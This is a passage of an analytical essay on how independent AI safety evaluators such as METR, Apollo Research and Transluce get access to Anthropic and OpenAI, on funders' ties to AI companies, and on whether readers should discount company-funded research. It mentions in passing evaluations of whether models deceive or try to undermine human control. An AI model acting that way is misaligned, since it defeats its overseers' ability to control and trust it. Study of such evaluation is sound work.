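A week later, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would see the private evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators had to be independent, which meant holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

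Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted information.

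METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

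This arrangement gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for its report, and Anthropic will then decide whether to trust it with more. Anthropic can fairly reply that an unfamiliar evaluator might leak a dangerous detail or misunderstand how its models work. But it could address both risks by checking the report for secrets and errors, without having the power to block the whole report.

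Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a large partnership to help Accenture's clients use Claude. Faculty's parent company therefore has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, the kind of financial tie that Anthropic itself warns against in its definition of independence.

### METR's November findings on Anthropic

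METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, are a good test of whether an evaluator will contradict a company it depends on. Anthropic said this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. After studying internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

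This is more convincing because it came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Faster research might have pleased investors, but the company can hardly have wanted an outsider to report that it had understated a risk. METR's need for access did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence behind that conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe, because a clear description would have revealed what had been removed.

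Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that he agreed with many of them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worried METR.

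McCandlish's argument about risk is reasonable, but it supports the same redactions as the company's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which was the reason for a particular redaction. METR can help because it has seen the redacted material. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions "justified on balance" and accurately marked. Such a judgement gives readers some assurance, though they still have to trust METR.

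Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that may not be enough because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement. If only the verdict is public, other researchers cannot challenge that judgement or develop better standards from it.

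### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or analyse AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the four organisations will have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

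The terms of access differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly how such limits affected its work.

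Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rule, which requires Apollo to either establish a fact independently or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. The rule could prevent mistakes based on a careless remark, but it also means Apollo can't publish something embarrassing on an employee's word alone. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to.

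Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of its terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can check for conflicts of interest and security problems. The staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what OpenAI refuses, and says its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

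Its most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish the results of its tests on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public has no other way to learn about such models. Transluce will test at least one, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so at least some people with power over releases will see them.

METR agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed in October. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence,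 but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is still in an awkward position to evaluate OpenAI.

The table compares the terms of METR's August investigation with two of the newer arrangements.

| Term | METR on the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI) | METR's embedded staff (Anthropic) | Transluce's pilot (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | None, but free access, hardware and office space | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
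| Choice of evaluator | OpenAI invited METR | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its staff |
| Scope | Seven questions about a period that OpenAI set | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined items, which METR can publicly question | Trade secrets and other non-public information |
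| Veto | None over conclusions | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over the report as a whole, but no results on internal-only models |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while the company fixes a security hole, but it is more of a problem if it lasts until after the model is released, when the findings can no longer affect the decision to release it.

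Mother Jones argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest of its own. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but he concluded that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

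In all three arrangements the company chose its evaluator, which makes industrial selection possible. The choices so far do not fit that pattern well. Anthropic gave its widest access to METR after METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and OpenAI invited METR back after the Hugging Face investigation.

From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. These developers will no longer be able to refuse all outside scrutiny, but each will still hire its own auditor.

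### Donors with ties to AI companies

Evaluators that refuse company money usually need donations, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have ties to AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes several of these ties and estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

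The essay gives $336 million both as the amount that Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety since 2017 and as its total for all causes since 2011. These claims cannot both be right. The essay also leaves out a more direct financial tie, since Anthropic's announcement of its 2021 investment round named Moskovitz as an investor. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced a grant.

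Dependence on a few donors can be a problem even if none of them interferes. According to the essay, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The fall may look worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Still, an organisation that relies on a few donors has good reason to care what they think of its work.

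METR's finances look more secure. METR confirms that it is funded by donations, and says its reports will disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. The essay says METR has deliberately avoided depending on any one donor, and names the Pew Charitable Trusts among its supporters. METR's list of updates includes a 2024 grant through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists, and the $71 million raised in 2026. Neither the total nor the number of donors shows how much of the money came from people who own shares in AI companies.

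SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, has closer ties to a company it assesses. According to the essay, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board has commented on how it calculates the ratings. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which could reflect either bias or better safety practices. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an evaluator biased toward Anthropic would have had little reason to do.

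People who receive this money often criticise AI companies in public. In reply to sceptics, an Open Philanthropy employee listed about 30 examples by its staff and grantees, including work on an index grading companies' safety and an open letter demanding protection for employees who warn about AI. The list was not a random sample, and it mistakenly included two journalists whose publication the foundation had never funded. But it is enough to refute the claim that such funding stops recipients from criticising AI companies.

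It does not show whether the funding makes criticism milder or rarer. Many grantees criticise OpenAI, but a donor with money in Anthropic or family there might not mind that. A better test would compare how often grantees and other researchers criticise Anthropic in particular. At least one item on the list criticised Anthropic, questioning the value of its research on what happens inside its models.

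### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI faced a dispute over its FrontierMath benchmark because it did not disclose a company's role in time. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. It contains several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but people use such tests to judge how quickly AI is becoming more powerful.

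On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by Epoch AI. Around the same time, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported its creation. Most people learned of this support only in January 2025, when an internet forum post drew attention to it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it either.

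Besides its financial role, OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back for checking. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

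No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine. When Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems.

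## Whether readers should and do discount company-funded research

Once people knew that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and seen most of its problems, they had to decide how far to trust o3's score. The credibility discount is how much less a reader trusts a finding because of who paid for it. Simple arithmetic can show how large the discount should be under given assumptions. Researchers have tested how much doctors and the public actually discount funded research, but hardly ever with findings about AI.

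### A worked example

Imagine 200 new AI models, 100 safe and 100 unsafe. A reader who knows nothing else about one of them should be 50% confident that it is safe. An independent tester passes 90 of the safe models, but also 20 of the unsafe ones. The companies' own tests are more lenient, and pass 98 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones. This can happen without anyone lying, for example if the companies choose easier tests or give a model the benefit of the doubt when a result is ambiguous.

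The independent tester passes 110 models, of which 90 are safe, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence in a model's safety from 50% to 82%. The companies pass 158 models, of which 98 are safe, so a pass from them should raise it only to 62%, a credibility discount of 20 percentage points.

Readers should not discount a company's report that a model failed. The independent tester fails 90 models, 80 of them unsafe, so a fail should make the reader 89% confident that a model is unsafe. The companies fail only 42, but 40 of those are unsafe, which justifies 95% confidence. A fail from these companies deserves slightly more trust because they fail a model only when the evidence against it is strong.

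The companies' tests are still less accurate overall. They give the wrong answer for 62 of the 200 models, compared with 30 for the independent tester, and nearly all their mistakes are passing dangerous models. But a company's pass is weak evidence of safety in this example, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake. It would be worthless only if the companies passed safe and unsafe models equally often.

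The discount also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who was already 90% confident that a model was safe should move to 98% if it passes an independent test and to 94% if it passes a company's test, a discount of only four points. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about how much a company's involvement matters even if they agree about how biased its tests are.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones yet, because that would require knowing which models are actually dangerous. The imaginary companies pass 1.44 times as many models as the independent tester does, somewhat higher than the average ratio of 1.27 that Cochrane found for drugs and medical devices.

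### Warnings that may serve the company

American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but can accept one that went against the speaker's own interests if the speaker is unavailable to testify. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI companies' warnings about their own technology, because those warnings may help or hurt the companies.

On one reading, these warnings go against the companies' interests, since they may scare off customers and invite regulation. Brundage leaned toward this view and thought people were too quick to dismiss the industry's warnings about fast progress as hype. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) mostly compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, but accepts that the comparison has limits because some AI leaders draw attention to the risks of what they are building.

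Hiscott also describes a more cynical reading, in which industry leaders may stress or exaggerate the danger to present themselves as the only people who can deal with it, and so gain more control over their own regulation. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers with ties to AI companies, suggests that companies may fund research on whether AI could wipe out humanity partly because it makes the technology seem enormously powerful.

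Many Americans share these suspicions. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In the poll, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by shaping the rules in favour of established ones, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure.

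The two readings lead to very different discounts. Suppose a company benefits from alarm, and its tests fail 80 of the 100 unsafe models but also 40 of the 100 safe ones. A fail from this company should make a reader only 67% confident that a model is dangerous, compared with 95% for a fail from the lenient companies in the first example. Together the two kinds of company would fail 162 models, 120 of them unsafe, so a reader who thinks each kind equally likely should be 74% confident. An independent warning would justify 89% confidence, so doubt about a company's motives makes even its honest warnings less useful.

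A company can also have conflicting motives, since its sales team may want a reassuring result while its safety team would get a bigger budget after an alarming one.

Readers can sometimes judge a warning by how much it harms the company that issues it. A general statement that AI will transform or endanger the world does the company little harm. Admitting its own failure does more, and doesn't make its model look more impressive. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its checks had not caught every faulty training environment in time. Findings about hacking are harder to classify, because a model that can break into a network may worry regulators but also attract customers who want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

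### Judging research on its merits

A common objection to discounting company-funded research is that readers should judge the work and ignore who paid for it. A sound argument remains sound when Anthropic has funded its author. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) found that doctors trusted company-funded drug trials less, however well the trials were designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried Kesselheim and colleagues because they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour. The journal that published their experiment also ran an editorial called "Believe the data", which NEJM Clinician lists beside it.

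*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* replies that many of a researcher's choices "aren't visible on the page". A reader usually can't tell whether scientists dropped inconvenient data points or thought of their hypothesis after seeing the results. Philosophical arguments are easier to check, but even when each step is valid, an author can mislead readers by choosing a convenient question, discussing weak objections at length and dismissing strong ones in a few sentences.

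How much readers should discount company-funded research depends on how much of it they can check. Someone who can follow every line of a mathematical proof has no reason to care who paid for it. With a safety test, however, the reader has to trust that the testers tried hard to make the model misbehave. A team that spent three months trying and a team that spent an afternoon could both truthfully report that they found no dangerous behaviour. It makes sense for readers to judge the parts they can check on their merits and discount the rest.

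The essay also points out that others besides companies have an interest. Its author, who is enthusiastic about AI, argues that philosophers build careers by finding ethical problems with it, that journals prefer critical articles, and that chatbots have made teachers' jobs harder. On this view, a few company-funded optimists make the literature more balanced. The author would also give less credit to work funded by the Mellon Foundation, because of its commitment to social justice. The author discloses that a different foundation supported the essay.

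This is a good reason to discount other research too, but a company-funded defence of AI is still what the company would want. The essay doesn't measure how strong either bias is.

### What open data and replication can change

Readers should discount company-funded research less when more of the work is open to inspection. Other researchers can use the data to see which results the original team left out of its analysis, and they can use the code to rerun the test and check whether a small change in the instructions turns a pass into a fail. *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that companies' failure to release findings on tobacco smoke and global warming delayed scientific debate and damaged trust in industry research. It recommends openness for both private and public research.

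In the worked example, suppose publishing the data and code made the companies more careful, so that they passed only 30 of the unsafe models instead of 60. A pass would then justify 77% confidence that a model was safe, and the discount would fall from 20 points to 5. Openness could have this effect even if few people looked at the data, as long as the companies thought someone might.

Replication can make the original funding almost irrelevant. If a company and an independent tester both pass a model, the reader should be 88% confident that it is safe, only six points more than after the independent pass alone. If the company passes it and the independent tester fails it, confidence should fall to 17%. Both figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the independent tester used the company's benchmark, it might repeat the company's errors, and its agreement would be weaker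 evidence.

This kind of openness is difficult for AI companies. Publishing a full test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could help someone make one. Open data also can't reveal a test that a company decided not to run. Even when a company has a good reason to withhold evidence, readers can't check it, so the discount should stay about the same.

### Experiments on doctors

Kesselheim's experiment is the best-known attempt to measure how readers react to company funding. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three made-up drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). They randomly varied the quality of each trial by changing features such as its size, dropout rate and length of follow-up. They also varied the statement about who had funded the trial.

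Kesselheim and colleagues found that the doctors in their study could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, the doctors rated its methods as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted trials most when the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, had paid for them. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that the doctors marked down strong and weak company-funded trials by similar amounts.

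The doctors were not clearly wrong to discount strong trials as much as weaker ones. A large, well-designed trial leaves less room for bias, but company-funded drug trials tend to be as well run as others and still produce more favourable results.

Two European experiments found no such discount. In one, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each received a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, all with conclusions that favoured the drug. The summary had no funding statement, named the funder, or named the funder and gave the authors' conflicts of interest. Compared with no statement, the doctors' confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the summary named only the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also gave the conflicts. Neither difference was statistically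 significant, but the experiment was designed to detect only a large effect, and the second result is compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to read a summary of a trial of a fictional drug, vinquerine, and rate the trial's credibility. Those who read that a company had funded the trial gave it an average of 4.64 out of 10, and those who read no such statement gave it 4.76, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed, at 8.0 out of 10 on average, that a drug company can influence a study's results.

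The psychiatrists did find good news less credible. They gave the trial an average credibility of 4.29 when vinquerine beat an existing drug, and 5.10 when it only matched the existing drug and had serious side effects. This resembles the reasoning in the worked example, except that the psychiatrists ignored who was reporting the result. By that reasoning, a company-funded trial that found serious side effects should have been especially believable, but Tijdink and colleagues found no sign that the result's effect on credibility depended on the funding.

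What the doctors knew about each experiment may explain much of the difference in results. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding statements, according to the NEJM article. The French and Dutch doctors did not know what the researchers were looking for, and some may not have noticed a line about funding at the end of a summary. Doctors may therefore discount company-funded research when something draws their attention to the money, but forget to otherwise.

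### Experiments on the public

The public reacts more clearly to a company's name. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each participant read that one or more of four partners would carry it out: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how fair the research would be, with questions such as whether the partners would hide important findings.

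Including Kellogg's in the partnership lowered the rating by 0.92 points. In a second experiment, with 627 people, about a study of genetically modified grain, it lowered the rating by 0.73 points. People who expected the research to be less fair were also less willing to change their diet based on the results or to share them. In a third experiment, people described the partnership in their own words, and 77% said something negative when Kellogg's was involved, compared with 28% when it was not. One participant was reminded of the tobacco industry.

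Adding respectable partners did not offset the effect of company involvement. Adding Purdue made no statistically significant difference in either of the first two experiments, and adding the advocacy group raised the rating by only 0.41 and 0.27 points. In the trans fats experiment, Kellogg's with all three partners scored 4.56, while Purdue alone scored 5.17. If people react to AI companies in the same way, a university co-author will do little to make a company's safety research more believable.

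Besley and colleagues measured how suspicious these participants were of a planned study, not whether they disbelieved a result. The participants were paid volunteers from a website, not a representative sample. However, the researchers chose Kellogg's because students viewed it more favourably than similar companies, so a less popular company might have drawn more suspicion.

Openness seems to reassure the public less than it should. In a German survey described in ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, 74% of people said they trusted findings more when researchers published the data. But when Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) had 588 people read invented study summaries, open practices had an inconsistent effect on trust. They found no evidence that openness made up for trust lost through private funding. In a study of 276 Austrians presented at SIPS (2025), a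 psychology conference, participants trusted open studies no more than others, even after a short introduction to open science.

This is understandable, because published data help only people who can analyse them or who know that someone else has. Most readers see only a statement that the data are available, which a weak study can include as easily as a strong one.

### Polls about AI companies

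Recent polls show that Americans have little trust in AI companies, but most of these polls are about the companies' power, not their research. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov carried out in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%.

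This finding is more believable because an AI company would not seem to gain from publishing it. But in its announcement Anthropic also mentions its own proposal for mandatory independent testing, which the results support, so the finding was partly useful to the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI and so has very different interests, got a similar result in a poll. Americans preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to decide how advanced AI develops, and technology companies came fourth.

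People also prefer outsiders to run safety tests. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a Gallup survey, found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Some people wanted more than one kind of tester, so the figures add up to more than 100%. People who want outside tests may still believe a company's own.

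Verasight came closer to asking about a finding. It asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Some 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The poll therefore gives little idea of how most people would react to a test result.

Direct comparisons between company and university scientists are older and mostly not about AI. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* cites a 2013 British survey in which 66% had a great deal of trust or complete trust in university scientists, compared with 32% for industry scientists and 34% for government scientists, so profit cannot be the only reason for distrust. University researchers who study AI may not have the usual advantage. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived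 More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans view AI science and scientists more negatively than science as a whole.

Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to the same AI safety result when it is attributed to a company or to a university, using both a reassuring and an alarming version. Until someone does, polls about companies are a poor guide to whether people believe what those companies report, because people's opinion of a company can easily differ from whether they believe its findings. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Elon Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many people, but most did not trust him to manage the danger.

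Americans' views of scientists in general contain a similar split. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 1,638 adults in which 84% were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their subject. Yet 70% thought scientists are more likely not to publish a finding that goes against the interests of the organisation running the study. Someone who holds both views can believe a company's published result and still suspect that the company has withheld less favourable ones.

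## Whether disclosure and other safeguards work

Readers who suspect a company of withholding results can rarely check, so they depend on rules that others enforce. Many journals require authors to disclose their ties, medical registries hold researchers to plans they filed in advance, and some funds give the companies that finance them no say in who gets the money. These safeguards address different effects of company money, and most have had little testing.

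### What authors have to disclose

Disclosure lets readers see who has a stake in a finding, so they can decide how much to trust it. It doesn't directly affect which questions researchers choose or which results go unpublished.

*Science* and *Nature* have some of the stricter disclosure rules. Brickley reports in *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial Conflicts* that both journals tightened their rules after critics wrote letters exposing authors who stood to gain or lose from their papers. Authors now have to report non-financial interests as well as financial ones, and *Science* also asks about personal beliefs that could bias a paper.

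AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the rules vary more. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, has required authors to declare who paid for the work and any related financial interests from the previous three years. The statement appears only in the final paper, because naming a funder during anonymous review could reveal who the authors are. Conferences also ask authors about recent employers and collaborators, but they don't publish the answers, which they use to avoid assigning a paper to a reviewer with ties to its authors. The main natural language processing conferences don't require a conflict-of-interest statement.

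Strict disclosure rules don't guarantee full disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined papers on social media in leading journals and found that a reader of the papers alone could have identified fewer than half of those with industry ties.

An author can also follow disclosure rules without telling readers where the money originally came from, if it passed through an intermediary. The tobacco company Philip Morris set up a foundation that funds research on smoking. University of Bath researchers looked at nine papers by authors with the foundation's money and found that only one explicitly named Philip Morris as the original source, according to Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* (2021). AI safety has a milder version of this problem. A researcher with a grant from Coefficient Giving would normally name Coefficient Giving, but few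 readers would know that its main donor invested in Anthropic.

Authors' disclosure statements don't cover the conferences' finances either. Freedom to Tinker's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2024) examined sponsorship of the top 25 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind were among the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences. One 2021 conference offered 34 benefits to sponsors that gave $50,000 or more. Many conferences didn't publish how much each sponsor gave.

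### The philosophers' open letter

Philosophy has become a test of disclosure because few of its journals ask about conflicts of interest, although AI companies now hire philosophers, pay them as consultants and fund their research. In the summer of 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor, who had studied industrial distraction, and Craig Callender published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require disclosure.

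Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the letter's central demand that authors report any potential conflict that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. These include financial ties, such as jobs, consulting, grants and investments, and non-financial ones, such as unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a relevant company's employees. Disclosing free access would matter a lot in AI safety, where many researchers depend on it.

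The letter also proposes a standard checklist, whose answers journals would publish with each paper. According to ScienceNet's *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (2026), a Chinese news report, the letter urges journals to add disclosures to papers already published and to correct or, if necessary, retract papers whose authors failed to disclose. More than 200 people had signed by mid-July, including the historian Naomi Oreskes.

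In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender argue that philosophy needs better conflict-of-interest policies. They point out that tobacco companies influenced science for decades using methods that stayed within academic norms, so the academics involved often didn't notice. Philosophy used to receive little private money, which may be why it never developed rules about such funding. On AI ethics, they say only that some people fear companies have captured the field, and that this "may or may not be right".

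### Objections to the letter

Much of the criticism came from people who accept disclosure in principle. Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the paperwork. He asked whether a free trip to an AI conference counts, and said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. O'Connor replied that professors in California already have to report privately funded travel. Lin, who is also a professor there, thought most of them don't. Two people who have thought about the question disagree about the rules they already work under, so a new checklist will have to be very specific. Another commenter suggested that each researcher keep one public register of interests and link to it from every paper, which would avoid most of the repetition.

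In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar supports disclosure of industry money but thinks three of the demands go too far. He argues that asking about close personal relationships is too broad, and that adding disclosures to old papers applies a rule that didn't exist when the authors submitted them. He would also correct a paper with a missing disclosure rather than retract it. Kumar seems right about retraction in most cases, because an undeclared grant doesn't make an argument invalid. Old papers are a harder case, because people still read and cite them, and adding a note doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

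His larger complaint is that the letter focuses on companies and leaves out ideology and foundations such as Mellon. But the letter's wording covers grants in general, so a philosopher with relevant Mellon money would also have to declare it. O'Connor and Callender name Mellon, Koch, Templeton and Open Philanthropy among the private funders that philosophy never developed rules for. Foundation money also doesn't all push research in the same political direction. Ciurria's *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* argues that research projects funded by the Koch Foundation show a right-wing bias.

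Kumar's better point is that declaring a grant changes little if most readers share the funder's values. They will see the funder's name and trust the paper as much as before.

Kumar also suspects that disclosure is only the first step. He argues that people who think AI companies resemble tobacco companies would want to stop the companies' research, and might use the disclosures to identify colleagues to shun. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, didn't object to declaring it but asked O'Connor and Callender whether they wanted journals to refuse industry-funded papers. Callender answered that they were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks disassociation is right in special cases such as tobacco. He mentioned a middle course at the University of California, where researchers may accept tobacco money but this triggers a special review.

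Some philosophers doubt that personal disclosures are feasible. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest* suggests that authors should start by assuming a claim is false if its truth would benefit them. That is good advice, but the experiments on auditors and advisers found that people underestimate their own bias. A proposal published by the International Science Council would shift the burden of disclosure to universities, which already track their funding carefully and could publish all their contracts, grants and gifts. Readers could then check what an author had declared about money that passed through the university, but not about private consulting or shares.

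### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Even a rule that people follow could fail or make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar up close gave each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers were paid more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

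Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers allowed for some of the bias after disclosure, but not enough. They earned less than they would have without disclosure, and their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that a fair warning leaves them free to pursue their own interest. In their later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), people considered biased advice more acceptable when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

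Other tests of disclosure had less alarming results. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found neither harm nor benefit. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for disclosure in AI safety, since some researchers can turn down a consulting fee or sell their shares. It doesn't apply to a company's own employees, who can't avoid the conflict without leaving.

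All these experiments tested strangers giving advice for small sums. A scientist has a reputation to protect and colleagues who may check the work, so disclosure is less likely to encourage exaggeration in a published paper. But nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers.

Peer reviewers don't seem to use disclosures much either. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don’t Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (2019) describes a randomised trial at a medical journal, in which some reviewers saw the authors' full disclosures and others did not. The two groups made similar recommendations and gave similar ratings for methods, conclusions and objectivity, even when the authors had conflicts of interest. The reviewers may have judged the papers correctly on their merits, but they couldn't tell from a manuscript which results its authors had left out.

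### Registering methods in advance

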